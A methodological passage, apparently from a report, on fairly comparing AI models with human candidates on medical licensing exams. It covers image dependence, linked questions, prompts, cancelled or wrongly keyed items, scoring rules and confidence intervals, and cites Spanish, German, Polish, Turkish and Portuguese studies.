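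The comparison with students has the same weakness. Students got so many text items wrong that their ratio could not have exceeded 3.5 even if they had missed every image item. An odds ratio, which compares the odds of a wrong answer on image items with the odds on text items, has no such ceiling. It is about 1.4 for students, 7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 20 for Mistral Large 3 and 28 for Opus. This supports the finding that images cause more trouble for models than for students.

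Polish specialist exams show a similar pattern. Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026), in *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, compared nine models with human examinees on questions for which they had the examinees' answers. The examinees scored 69.75% on text questions and 70.14% on questions with images. GPT-5.6, with reasoning switched on, scored 86.70% and 77.78%, and was the only model to beat the examinees on image questions.

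### Checking that the model uses the image

A correct answer to a question with an image doesn't show that the model used the image. The text may reveal the answer, or the model may choose the answer usually associated with the body part shown. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) explains that researchers can only find out by changing the image and checking whether the answer changes.

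Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues tested two related models, Google's Gemma-3-27B and its medical version, MedGemma-27B, on 171 image questions from the Spanish residency exam. Each model answered every question once with the correct image, once with no image and once with an image from a different question.

| Model | Correct image | No image | Wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 67.8% | 69.6% | 67.3% |
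| MedGemma-27B | 62.6% | 64.9% | 63.2% |

The correct image made no measurable difference. For Gemma, the 95% confidence interval for its effect compared with no image ran from −7.0 to +2.9 points, so a benefit of more than about three points is unlikely. The images had some effect, since 13% to 20% of answers changed, but as many changed for the worse as for the better. More than half of the questions got a correct answer under all three conditions.

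These models may be poor at reading medical images, or many of the questions may not need one. The test cannot fully separate these explanations. Nobody gave candidates the questions without the images, so it is unclear how many could answer from the text. Both models are also fairly small and answered without reasoning first, so the result is weak evidence about Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got 97% of the image items right in the German year 2 exam.

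On other questions, some models clearly do use images. In *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026), small models scored 7 to 20 points lower without the medical images. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) took 60 questions from the Italian state exam that explicitly required the image and replaced every image with a blank. According to *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), this lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o by more than 25% and that of three other models by less than 10%.

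It therefore helps to sort the questions before testing by how much they depend on the image. Pokrywka and colleagues found that the image was unnecessary in 15 of their 286 questions, complemented the text in 131 and was the main source of information in 140. The German study did not classify its questions this way. The researchers suspect that images lower models' accuracy less in the year 5 exam because its patient histories give away part of the answer, but they could not check this.

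Pokrywka and colleagues withheld images without telling their models, because earlier work had found that models do markedly worse when told to guess without the image. Erasing only the abnormality from a scan is a more precise test than removing or swapping the whole image, which changes everything in the picture at once.

### Keeping linked questions together

In the German year 5 exam, 55% to 65% of items belong to case vignettes, in which several questions in a row concern the same patient. Sending the model each question separately would leave out information that candidates have. For example, if the second question shows a heart tracing and the third is about how to treat the problem, a model given only the third would lack the tracing needed to identify the problem.

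Cirkel and colleagues sent each item with the text of its vignette and any earlier questions and answer options from the same case. They left out the correct answers and the model's own earlier answers.

A later question in a vignette may depend on an image in an earlier one, so the researchers excluded the first item with an image and every later item in that vignette from the text-only subset. This removed 62 items that had no image of their own, but those items still counted towards the full-exam scores of the models that could process images.

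The conditions still weren't quite the same as the students'. Students can read ahead, and a later question sometimes gives away an earlier answer, for example by naming the diagnosis. The models couldn't read ahead, which may have lowered their scores slightly. Sending the whole vignette at once would fix this for models that can process images.

It makes sense to ask each unrelated question in a new chat, as Benito and colleagues did, so that earlier questions and answers cannot influence later ones.

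### Language and prompt

It is safest to give the model the questions in the exam's original language. A translator may clear up an ambiguity that candidates had to deal with, or introduce a new one. Cirkel and colleagues used German throughout, and both Spanish studies used Spanish.

The language of the questions may not matter much for strong current models. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested models on 172 rheumatology questions from the Spanish residency exam, in both Spanish and English. GPT-6 Luna made four errors in each language, and three other models made two or three more errors in one language than in the other. The test covered only one specialty, and both languages have plenty of medical text online, so the result may not apply to languages with less.

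The wording of the prompt can matter far more. Lasik and colleagues noticed that an earlier test of models on Polish exams had included a sample answer in its instructions to show the format, and that models tended to copy the sample's letter. They wrote a simpler instruction and, where possible, restricted replies to valid options. The average score of the medical model Meditron3-70B rose from 16.8%, below the 20% expected from guessing, to 55.8%. Two Polish models swapped places in the ranking, while the score of the best model, Qwen3.5-122B, barely changed. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the effect of each is unknown, but Meditron3's old score was clearly a poor measure of its medical knowledge.

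Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues gave their models the same 108 questions in two ways. When the models had to explain every option instead of replying with just a number, three of them lost 4 to 5 points and Gemma-3-27B lost 15. If a study reports both accuracy and explanations, readers need to know whether both came from the same replies.

Researchers also have to decide how much to tell the model about the exam. Cirkel and colleagues deliberately didn't tell the models that the questions came from the German licensing exam. They suggest that this may have lowered the models' scores on questions about law and official guidelines, where the right answer depends on the country. Candidates know which country's exam they are sitting, so it would be fair to tell the model too.

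Follow-up prompts are harder to justify, because candidates can check their work but nobody prompts them to reconsider each answer. Benito and colleagues asked the models "Are you sure?" after each answer and used the second answers when comparing the models with candidates. This raised GPT-4o's score by two questions out of 176 and OpenAI o1's by one, so it made little difference here.

### Search, tools and two meanings of "equal"

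Many models can now search the web, run calculations and consult medical databases. Candidates in these exams have no internet access, and Cirkel and colleagues gave their models no tools either. Search also causes a problem with past papers, because a model may find the official answer key even if its training data is uncontaminated.

Some researchers think that fair conditions should be as close to identical as possible, with the model and the candidates getting the same questions and images and no outside help. This shows how a model's score compares with candidates' scores on a closed-book exam. It also makes the result easier to interpret, because a high score can't come from a search engine. The conditions are never fully identical, since a model has learned from far more text than any candidate could read, but that difference is part of what the comparison measures.

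Others think each side should work as it normally does. A doctor can look things up and ask the patient another question, and a medical AI product may be able to do the same. The comparison then shows which would perform better in practice. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski describes a dispute of this kind over ChatGPT Health. Researchers reported that it underestimated the severity of 52% of situations that needed emergency attention, but they had made it choose one option after a single message. A member of OpenAI's health team replied that when the company reran the test and allowed follow-up questions, the model asked for more information in over 80% of the apparently concerning cases.

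OpenAI's objection is reasonable for a claim about how the product treats patients. It would carry little weight for a licensing exam, where candidates can't ask follow-up questions either. (Asking for more information is also not the same as reaching the right decision.)

Mixing the two approaches makes a result hard to interpret. Benito and colleagues turned off internet access for GPT-4o but not for their panel of teachers, so the panel's narrow lead doesn't show that the teachers knew more. The same problem arises when a model with web access beats closed-book candidates. Researchers interested in both questions can run the test twice, once with no help for either side and once with each side's usual resources, and report the results separately.

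### Runs, versions and settings

Cirkel and colleagues asked each model each question once. They repeated a request up to three times after a technical fault or an empty reply, but never because an answer was wrong or badly formatted. A rule like this is essential because retrying unsatisfactory answers gives the model extra attempts that candidates don't get.

Readers also can't tell from a single run how much the score would vary by chance. Researchers can run the test several times and report the average, as long as they decide the number of runs in advance. Reporting only the best run would be like letting a candidate sit the exam five times and keep the highest mark. Researchers can also score the most common answer across runs, but they should label the result clearly because this tests a different system from one that answers once.

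A model's name is not enough to identify what researchers tested. Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that companies update hosted models without notice, so they recorded the exact identifier, settings and time of every request. In the German study, "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05" names a dated version but "gemini-3.1-pro-preview" does not, so the dates of testing matter more.

The amount of reasoning can matter as much as the choice of model. In the Polish specialist exams, the small model GPT-5.4-nano scored 41.22% on text questions with reasoning off and 64.36% with it on. Cirkel and colleagues used the highest available reasoning setting in their main comparison, but they warn that one company's highest setting may use far more computation than another's. Their result therefore does not show which system is better with the same amount of computation.

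Unequal settings can also distort a comparison between models in the same family. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that Qwen 3.5 35B beat the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B by only 1.4 points, but the smaller model had reasoning on and the larger one had it off. With reasoning off for both, the larger model led by 4.3 points.

A study should publish at least the following:

| What to record | Why readers need it |
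|---|---|
| Exact model identifier and the dates of testing | The same name may later refer to a different model |
| Published training cut-off, or a note that there is none | Readers can check which exams came later |
| Reasoning setting, temperature (which controls randomness) and any limit on reply length | Each can change the answers |
| Numerical precision, for downloaded models | Compressed versions may perform differently from the original |
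| Full prompt in the original language, including any system instructions | Small differences in wording can shift scores |
| Which items included images, and in what format | Readers can compare scores on the same items |
| How the researchers presented linked questions | A missing vignette can make an item unanswerable |
| Tools and internet access | A model with search is taking an open-book exam |
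| Number of runs and the rule for retries | Readers can see how many attempts the model had |

Researchers should also keep every raw reply so that they can rescore the answers if the exam authority later changes the answer key. The model may no longer be available to rerun by then.

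## Handling cancelled, wrongly keyed and ambiguous questions

Some exam questions turn out to have no single right answer, or a right answer that differs from the official key. Spain's residency exam dropped 32 of 1,175 questions for these reasons between 2009 and 2013, according to *Technical flaws in multiple-choice questions in the access exam to medical specialties* (Rodríguez-Díez, Alegre and colleagues, 2016). In January 2026 it dropped 6 of 210. Both figures are a little under 3%, but the best models now answer 98% or 99% of questions correctly, so how a study treats six questions can matter more than the difference between two models.

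### How a bad question comes to light

Two options may be equally defensible, for example because two guidelines recommend different drugs. The answer key may be wrong because of a keying error or because the evidence has changed since someone wrote the question. Or the question may lack something candidates need, such as a laboratory value or a legible image.

Candidates find many of the faults in exam questions and answer keys. Spain's health ministry (Ministerio de Sanidad) published a provisional key to an exam for state-employed doctors and allowed three calendar days for objections. On its *Formulario de alegaciones a la plantilla provisional de respuestas correctas*, candidates give the question number, their reason, and whether they want the examiners to cancel the question or change its answer. Bolivia's health ministry (Ministerio de Salud y Deportes) accepts requests to review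 its 2026 residency exam on grounds that include ambiguity and more than one valid answer.

Appeals can miss faulty questions, because candidates who got the point have little reason to complain. Examiners can also look for odd patterns in the answers. Westacott, Badger and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Item Generation*, did this for a 50-question practice test that 2,218 final-year students sat at 12 British medical schools. They reviewed any question that a low proportion of students answered correctly or that had a negative point-biserial correlation. A negative correlation means that students marked right on the question tended to have lower total scores than those marked wrong. A wrong key can cause this, because the best students choose the correct option and are marked wrong.

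After the review, the researchers dropped three questions. Two had two correct answers, and the third tested postgraduate knowledge and didn't make clear which calculation was required. A fourth question also had more than one correct answer in some versions of the test, but its statistics showed no sign of a problem. The researchers noticed it only when they read the versions, and then recalculated their results on the remaining 46 questions.

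A low rate of correct answers is, on its own, weak evidence that a question is faulty. García-Hidalgo and colleagues analysed 828 questions from Spain's 2026 exams, and on 147 of them the most popular answer among candidates was a distractor. On average, only 24.4% of candidates chose the key on these questions, but the models chose it 79.5% of the time, so most of the questions were probably hard but correctly keyed. The ten questions that all twelve model configurations missed would be a better place to look for errors.

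### What exam bodies do about it

Spain replaces cancelled questions with reserve questions in its residency exam and in other medical exams. The Ministerio de Sanidad's exam for state doctors, *Cuerpo de Médicos Titulares*, has 120 questions and 10 reserves. INGESA, a Spanish public health agency, also used reserve questions after candidates challenged parts of its March 2026 exam for family doctors.

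Paraguay has used two other remedies. CONAREM's *Concurso de Admisión a las Residencias Médicas* (2026), which gives the results of the national exam for subspecialty training, records that every internal medicine candidate received the point for question 4. In gynaecology, the examiners set option A as the correct answer to question 1.

Under Germany's licensing regulations for doctors, the *Approbationsordnung für Ärzte*, examiners must disregard faulty questions and reduce the total accordingly, provided the reduction puts no candidate at a disadvantage. Cirkel and colleagues likewise left invalidated items out of their German comparison.

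Examiners could also accept two answers when both are defensible, but on the Spanish objection form candidates can only ask for a cancellation or a different answer.

Removing a question and crediting everyone produce the same ranking, since neither gives one candidate an advantage over another. But the choice can affect who passes when the pass mark is fixed. If five of 100 questions are invalid, a candidate with 57 right answers on the other 95 scores 60% if the five are removed and 62% if they are credited. The other remedies can change the ranking as well as the scores.

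| Remedy | Effect on candidates | How to mark the model |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the question | Same ranking, smaller total | Leave the question out |
| Credit everyone | Same ranking, higher scores | Leave it out for both sides, or credit both sides |
| Change the key | Those who chose the new answer gain a point, and those who chose the old one lose it | Use the final key |
| Accept two answers | Those who chose the second answer gain a point | Accept either answer |
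| Use a reserve question | Depends on who answered the reserve correctly | Ask the model the reserves too, and count only those that counted for candidates |

It is usually best to leave out credited questions for both sides, because a free point is no evidence of knowledge.

### Three scores from the same answers

Suppose an exam has 100 questions, the authority cancels 5, and a model answers 76 of the remaining 95 correctly. The model scores 80.0% (76/95) if the researchers remove the cancelled questions, 81.0% (81/100) if they count all five as correct, and 76.0% (76/100) if they count all five as wrong.

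Now suppose the authority reports that candidates averaged 77%, including the five free points. Candidates therefore averaged 72 right answers on the 95 valid questions, which is 75.8%. Only two of the six possible pairings are fair:

| Model's score | Against 75.8% (valid questions only) | Against 77% (with the credit) |
|---|---|---|
| 80.0% (removed) | **Fair: model leads by 4.2 points** | Unfair: lead shrinks to 3.0 |
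| 81.0% (credited) | Unfair: lead grows to 5.2 | **Fair: model leads by 4.0 points** |
| 76.0% (counted as wrong) | Unfair: lead shrinks to 0.2 | Unfair: model trails by 1.0 |

The two fair pairings differ slightly because four questions are a larger share of 95 than of 100. In the bottom right-hand cell, the model appears to score lower than candidates it beat by four questions. A researcher could easily make this mistake by marking the cancelled questions against a key that has no answer for them, then copying the candidates' average from the authority's website.

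Marking against the provisional key gives another figure. If the model chose the original answer to three of the five cancelled questions, it would score 79%.

Subtracting the five points works here because every candidate received all of them. It doesn't work on a rescaled mark, or on a Spanish exam total in which wrong answers lose points. In those cases, researchers need the number of right answers on the valid questions.

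### Why one exam has 200 valid questions in one paper and 203 in another

*Frontier Large Language Models on the 2026 Spanish MIR Examination* (Carpio Salmerón, Carazo-Casas and colleagues, 2026) counts 200 valid questions in Spain's January 2026 residency exam for doctors. García-Hidalgo and colleagues count 203 in the same exam, although five researchers worked on both papers.

The exam booklet, Ministerio de Sanidad's *Pruebas Selectivas 2025*, contains 200 questions and 10 reserve questions. Carpio Salmerón and colleagues report that the final key cancelled six questions and that six reserves replaced them, keeping the total at 200. They ignored the four unused reserves, as the authority did when it marked candidates.

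García-Hidalgo and colleagues instead kept every question that had an official key and that the authority had not cancelled. This rule includes the unused reserve questions, which explains why their total is above 200. But with six of the 210 questions cancelled, 204 should remain, one more than their total of 203. They may have dropped one question for some other reason, or they may have used a version of the key that cancelled seven. A list of question numbers and the date of the key would show which explanation is correct.

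The discrepancy barely affects the best scores. GPT-5.2 at high effort scored 199 out of 200 in one paper and 202 out of 203 in the other, which is 99.5% in both. The academy teachers scored 194 out of 200 and 197 out of 203, which is 97.0% in both.

The chatbot of Healthcademia, the company that funded both studies, scored 85.5% (171 out of 200) in the first paper and 86.6% in the second. The second paper's totals imply 174 right answers out of 201, so two of the 203 questions are missing from the denominator, perhaps because the chatbot gave no usable answer. Counting those two as wrong would lower the score to 85.7%.

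The nursing results in the second paper have a larger problem. García-Hidalgo and colleagues list 220 valid nursing questions, but the Ministerio de Sanidad's booklet has only 210, including reserves. They had no usable candidate data for ten of the 220. GPT-5.2 at high effort correctly answered 795 of all 839 items in the four exams and 794 of the 828 in the main analysis. It therefore got only one of the 11 items outside the main analysis right, and ten of those 11 are the nursing questions without candidate data.

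A model that answers 96% of all other questions correctly is unlikely to get almost all of these questions wrong for lack of knowledge. The questions themselves may be faulty, for example because an entry was duplicated with a mismatched answer key. Excluding them would raise the model's nursing score from 90.5% to at least 94.3%.

Item numbers are useful only if readers know which version of the exam they refer to. Spanish candidates receive versions with the questions in different orders, so question 45 in one may be question 112 in another. Carpio Salmerón and colleagues identify both the version they used (Version 0) and the final answer key. A full report would also list the item numbers of the cancelled questions, the reserve questions that counted, and any questions for which a model's reply was unusable.

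### Flaws that nobody cancelled

Many flawed questions still count toward the official score. Rodríguez-Díez and colleagues checked the 1,143 questions kept in the Spanish exams of 2009 to 2013 against a list of 18 kinds of flaw adapted from NBME's guidelines. Depending on the year, 68% to 72% of the questions had at least one flaw.

The most common flaw, in 50% to 57% of questions, was that candidates could not answer without reading the options. Such a question takes longer to answer but can still have one clearly correct option, so the 70% figure is not the share of questions with a wrong or disputed answer. Five doctors agreed on common criteria and then divided the questions by specialty, so most ratings depend on one doctor's judgement.

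Flaws that reward exam technique are more worrying for a comparison with models. They include a correct answer that is longer than the others or repeats a word from the question. The share of questions with such a flaw fell from 30% in 2009 to 20% in 2012 and 2013, but García-Hidalgo and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option would still score 34.6% on the four exams of 2026, compared with 25% for guessing. However, once the researchers had allowed for how hard candidates found the questions, the models were no more accurate on those that a simple program could solve from surface clues than on other questions. Such clues probably contribute little to scores above 90%.

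Wrong keys and missing information affect scores more directly. Google's researchers checked for both in MedQA, the set of American licensing questions, when they introduced their medical model Med-Gemini in 2024 (Saab and colleagues, *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*). At least three American physicians reviewed each test question. The reviewers unanimously judged about 7.4% of questions unfit: 3.8% lacked information, 2.9% probably had a wrong key and 0.7% were ambiguous. Excluding these questions raised Med-Gemini's accuracy from 91.1% to 91.8%. Excluding questions by majority vote instead removed about a fifth of the test and raised accuracy to 92.9%.

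The small rise is surprising, because removing the unfit questions would have raised the model's score to about 98% if it had failed them all. The published percentages imply that it gave the official answer to roughly four in five of them. Some were probably answerable anyway, since a missing scan doesn't always matter. The model may also have learned some official answers, including wrong ones, from copies of MedQA online.

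The physicians reviewed the whole test, which is the right approach. Reviewing only the questions a model got wrong can only raise its score, because this misses the undeserved points it gained by agreeing with a wrong key. If a full review is too expensive, researchers can review all the wrong answers and a random sample of the right ones. The reviewers should not see what the model chose, and any correction must also apply to the human scores.

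### Using models to look for ambiguity

Models might help examiners find bad questions before candidates see them. Lombardi, Destere and colleagues (2026), in *Ambiguity Detection in Medical Exams via Large Language Models*, tested this on 264 questions from emergency and intensive care exams at a French medical school. They gave each question to ChatGPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral's Le Chat and DeepSeek R1, then applied four kinds of warning tag, of which a question could carry at most three:

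- **Ambiguity**: at least two models were wrong, and they gave different wrong answers.
- **Low performance**: the models' average mark was below half, with little variation between them.
- **Incoherence**: the models' marks varied widely (so a question with this tag can't also have the low performance tag).
- **Subjective ambiguity**: at least two models described the question as ambiguous when asked.

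The ambiguity tag appeared on at least 171 of the 264 questions (65%), so an examiner who followed it would have to reread most of the exam. The tag measures disagreement between models, which clear but difficult questions also cause. The marking scheme gave partial credit according to how many options an answer got wrong, so two models could easily give different wrong answers by differing on a single option. When asked directly, the models gave far fewer warnings, and in the 2025 exams no two models called the same question ambiguous.

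Lombardi and colleagues also gave each part of an exam a quality score out of 20. This is the models' average mark, weighted so that questions with more tags count for less (a question with two tags has a third of the normal weight). A clearly written case will therefore get a low quality score if the models often get it wrong, and a badly written one will get a high score if they answer it correctly.

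The tags could still help examiners decide which questions to reread first. They would be a poor basis for excluding questions from a comparison with people, because models do badly on the tagged questions. A stronger test would mix cancelled questions with sound ones and check how many of each the models flagged.

### Cancelled questions as a separate test

Cancelled questions should be left out of accuracy scores, but they can show whether a person or model detects that something is wrong. A doctor should be able to say that the information does not support any of the choices, but ordinary exams give no credit for this. Candidates for the Spanish state doctors' exam are told that exactly one of the four options is correct, and a model that follows such an instruction will choose the least bad one.

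*Large Language Models Lack Essential Metacognition for Reliable Medical Reasoning* (Griot and colleagues, 2025) introduced MetaMedQA, a modified version of MedQA that lets models object to a question. It added two options to each question, one for "none of the above" and one for not knowing or being unable to answer. In some questions, a wrong answer replaced the correct one, so that "none of the above" became correct. Others were impossible to answer, including some about an invented organ. Most of the twelve models never chose the "cannot answer" option when it was correct. GPT-4o did better when its instructions explained how the test worked, so part of the failure came from the models treating every question as answerable. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

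Researchers can run a similar test with questions that an exam authority actually cancelled. They should mix these with valid questions, because a solver that objects to everything would catch every bad one. They can then report the share of cancelled questions the solver objected to and the share of valid questions it objected to by mistake. Asking the solver for its reason also helps, because an objection that names a second defensible answer is better evidence than "none of the above" alone.

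One exam has too few cancelled questions to measure precisely how often a model detects them. Even if a model spotted all six in the 2026 Spanish exam, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate would extend down to 54%. Pooling several years helps, but the lists of cancelled questions are public, and a model is less likely to have seen recent ones in training.

People need the same chance as the model to object to a flawed question. Candidates' original exam answers cannot serve as the comparison, because candidates could only mark an option or leave a blank, and a blank may only mean that they were unsure. Researchers would have to recruit people and give them the same extra options, instructions and mix of questions as the model.

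Researchers could instead imitate the appeals process by giving the model the exam paper and the provisional key, then asking it which questions it would challenge and why. Doctors could do the same task with the same time limit and reference works, and the exam authority's final decisions would show which challenges succeeded.

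## Scoring accuracy and comparing it with human results

After deciding which questions count, researchers have to turn right, wrong and blank answers into scores. Suppose a 200-question exam uses the marking scheme of Spain's residency exam, which gives three marks for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for a blank. A model gets 160 right and 40 wrong. A candidate gets 150 right and 20 wrong and leaves 30 blank.

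| Measure | Model | Candidate | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks | 3 × 160 − 40 = 440 | 3 × 150 − 20 = 430 | Model, by 10 marks |
| Right answers as a share of all 200 questions | 80% | 75% | Model, by 5 points |
| Right answers as a share of questions answered | 80% | 88.2% | Candidate, by 8.2 points |

Counting right answers as a share of the questions answered overstates the candidate's accuracy relative to the model's, because the candidate probably skipped the questions they knew least about, while the model had to attempt them all. Counting them as a share of all questions favours the model, because it gets credit for lucky guesses that the candidate declined to make. If the candidate had guessed blindly on the 30 blanks, they would have got about 7.5 right and 22.5 wrong, which would leave their marks at 430 but raise their share of right answers to 78.75% of all questions.

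Marks are therefore the fairest measure here, and also what the candidates were trying to maximise. A model that always answers is not at a disadvantage, because an answer earns marks on average if it has more than a one in four chance of being right.

The choice of measure matters less when candidates leave few questions blank. García-Hidalgo and colleagues report that in Spain's January 2026 exam for doctors, the average candidate correctly answered 65.3% of all questions and 67.7% of those they attempted. This difference hardly matters when a model scores 99.5%, but a model that scored 66% would beat the average candidate on the first measure and fall below it on the second.

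Researchers should also avoid comparing a percentage of right answers with a percentage of the maximum marks. The candidate's 430 marks are 71.7% of the possible 600, so comparing that figure with the model's 80% of right answers would inflate the model's lead to 8.3 percentage points. If researchers publish the number of right, wrong and blank answers for both the model and the candidate, readers can work out any of these figures.

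### Pass mark, mean and percentile

A pass mark shows whether the model met the exam's minimum standard, but the number of right answers needed to pass depends on the scoring rule. The Ministerio de Sanidad (2026) rules for a different exam, which has 50 questions, give one mark for a right answer, deduct a third of a mark for a wrong one and set the pass mark at half the maximum. A candidate can pass with 25 right answers and 25 blanks, while a model that answers every question needs 32 right answers, or 64%.

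Saying that a model "passed" an exam tells readers almost nothing when the exam has almost no standard to meet, as with Spain's medical residency exam. *Posicionamiento Acceso al MIR* (2026), by the Spanish medical students' council (CEEM), notes that the exam lost its cut-off mark in the 2024–25 round. Candidates now only need to score above zero, which a program that picked all 200 answers at random would do a little under half the time.

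The candidates' mean shows whether the model did better than average, but not what share of candidates the model outscored. If candidates average 75% and their scores are roughly bell-shaped, a model that scores 80% outscores about 84% of them when the standard deviation is 5 points, and about 69% when it is 10 points.

The most useful figure for an exam that ranks people is the model's percentile, which is the share of candidates who scored below it. Calculating it requires the full distribution of scores. For the Spanish residency exam, researchers can mark the model's answers under the same rule as the candidates' and count how many candidates scored lower in the results that the Ministerio de Sanidad publishes. They should exclude the points candidates get for their university record, because a model has no equivalent.

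### How uncertain is a score of 80%?

A model's score could have come out differently because the examiners could have chosen other questions, or because the model could have given other answers to the same ones. A confidence interval shows how large the combined effect might be. For a single run, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

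Here $\hat p$ is the share of right answers, $n$ is the number of questions, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 160 right answers out of 200, the interval runs from 73.9% to 85.0%.

The more familiar formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives 74.5% to 85.5%, which is nearly the same. It works less well on short exams and for very high scores. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the familiar 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets everything right, that interval also has zero width, which wrongly implies that the model's true accuracy must be 100%. The Wilson interval for 32 right answers out of 32 runs from 89.3% to 100%.

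Both formulas assume that the questions are independent. Questions about the same patient often are not, because a model that misreads the case may get several wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error, which allows for similar results within each group of questions. This made the standard error three times as large on one reading test with many questions per passage, but only about 10% larger on another. An exam with long case vignettes needs the same correction.

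### Why extra runs do not add questions

Researchers often run a model several times to get a more precise score. This helps, but only up to a point, because every run uses the same questions. Miller separates the two sources of uncertainty like this:

$$\text{variance of the score} = \frac{V_{\text{questions}} + V_{\text{answers}}/K}{n}$$

$V_{\text{questions}}$ measures how much the model's chance of being right varies from question to question. $V_{\text{answers}}$ measures how much its results vary when it answers the same question repeatedly, and $K$ is the number of runs. Adding questions reduces both parts of the variance, but adding runs reduces only the second.

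In Miller's worked example, the model's chance of being right ranges evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. For a 200-question exam, this gives the following 95% margins:

| Runs of the same 200 questions | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 1 | ±6.9 points |
| 2 | ±5.7 points |
| 4 | ±4.9 points |
| 6 | ±4.6 points |
| Unlimited | ±4.0 points |

Running a 200-question exam four times produces 800 replies. A researcher who treats these as answers to 800 separate questions will report a margin of error of 3.5 points when it should be 4.9. The correct margin comes from averaging the four scores for each question and then calculating the uncertainty across the 200 averages.

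Lowering the temperature to reduce randomness does not solve the problem either. It makes the runs agree, but the model can then always get a question right that it would otherwise get right 60% of the time, and always get one wrong that it would otherwise get right 40% of the time. In Miller's true-or-false example, this triples the variation between questions, so the score is as uncertain as after a single ordinary run, and further runs cannot reduce that uncertainty.

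Repeated runs are still worth doing. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a free program for these calculations, the same model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

### Three runs of a Turkish exam

Researchers who run a model several times also have to decide when to count a question as correct. In *AI performance in emergency medicine fellowship examination*, Şan, Akkan Öz and colleagues (2025) gave four models the same 60 questions from a Turkish specialist exam on three separate days. They reported three kinds of accuracy. "Overall" accuracy counts a question only if all three answers were right, "strict" accuracy requires at least two, and "ideal" accuracy at least one.

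The last column below shows the average accuracy per run, also calculated from the published counts. The bottom row shows the average score from guessing at random among each question's five options.

| Model | All three right ("overall") | At least two right ("strict") | At least one right ("ideal") | Average per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 90.0% | 95.0% | 96.7% | 93.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 80.0% | 91.7% | 95.0% | 88.9% |
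| Claude 3.5 | 83.3% | 88.3% | 93.3% | 88.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 76.7% | 85.0% | 91.7% | 84.4% |
| Blind guessing | 0.8% | 10.4% | 48.8% | 20.0% |

Claude scored higher than Gemini on "overall" accuracy but lower on the other measures. Claude's answers were more consistent, which helps when all three have to be right, but it also got four questions wrong every time, compared with three for Gemini.

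The average per run is the right figure to compare with human candidates' scores, because candidates sit the exam once. Under "ideal" accuracy, the model gets three attempts at every question. "Overall" accuracy is harsher than an exam, but it is useful to someone who wants to know how many questions the model gets right every time. Şan and colleagues could not compare any of these figures with doctors' scores because the exam's results had not yet come out.

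Stating the scoring rule in words avoids confusion, because the names are easy to misread. Most papers use "overall accuracy" for the plain percentage of right answers, and one figure caption in this paper uses "strict" for all three right.

The study also shows that three runs can add little precision. Gemini's three answers were all correct or all incorrect on 51 of the 60 questions. Its results imply a margin of error of about 8 points for one run and 6.5 points for the average of three. Even with unlimited runs, the margin would stay above 5 points because there are only 60 questions.

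### A Portuguese interval that treats the model's score as exact

*ChatGPT's Performance on Portuguese Medical Examination Questions* (Prazeres, 2025) compared two free ChatGPT models with the doctors who sat Portugal's 2023 exam for specialist training places. The exam ranks candidates, with no pass mark and no penalty for wrong answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the first 75 questions and GPT-4o mini the other 75, except for the one image question in each half, which GPT-4o answered.

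On the first half, the models scored 41 out of 75. The human mean was 6.04 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.65 to 6.43. That interval looks surprisingly narrow for a test with 75 questions.

The interval is so narrow because Prazeres used a one-sample t test, which compares a group of scores with a fixed number. The test accounts for variation among the many candidates but treats the model's score of 41 as exact. The sampling of questions alone gives that score a standard error of $\sqrt{41 \times 34 / 75}$, or 4.3 points, and a margin of error of about 8 points.

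People and models answered the same questions, so a harder exam would probably have lowered both scores. This makes the difference between them only slightly more certain. If the share of candidates who got each question right had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and a correlation of 0.3 with the model's results, the margin of error would still be about 8 points, and the human lead could be anywhere from −2 to +14 points.

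Which treatment is right depends on the claim:

| Claim | What could have been different | Appropriate result |
|---|---|---|
| The model scored below the average of everyone who sat this paper | Nothing, if the records are complete | 41 against about 47, with no interval |
| The model's recorded score is below the average for candidates like these | The candidates | 5.65 to 6.43 points |
| The model would score below average if it took this paper again | The model's answers | An interval from repeated runs |
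| The model would score below average on other papers of this kind | The questions, the answers and the candidates | Roughly −2 to +14 points |

Prazeres' interval is therefore correct for a claim about that score on that exam paper, but it does not support a general conclusion that the model knows less than the candidates. The same applies to the second half. The human mean there was 5.58 points below the models' score of 49, with an interval of 5.25 to 5.90, but question sampling again gives a margin of about 8 points.

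GPT-3.5's answers also seem to have been unstable. When Prazeres asked "Are you sure?" after each one, its score on the 74 text questions fell from 40 to 28, because 24 right answers became wrong and 12 wrong ones became right. This is not the same as a second run, since the question may have prompted the model to change its answers, but it is one more reason not to treat 41 as a fixed quantity.

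Another problem was that each model answered a different half of the questions. GPT-4o mini had the harder half, on which candidates averaged about 43, compared with about 47 on the other. It scored 8 points more than GPT-3.5, but its advantage was 11.6 points after adjusting for the candidates' averages. Giving both models all the questions would have made this adjustment unnecessary.

### Testing people and models on the same questions

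When two test-takers answer the same questions, comparing them question by question is usually more precise than comparing their totals. The same questions tend to be hard for both, and a paired comparison removes that shared variation. Miller calculates that a correlation of 0.5 between two models' results cuts the variance of the difference by a third.

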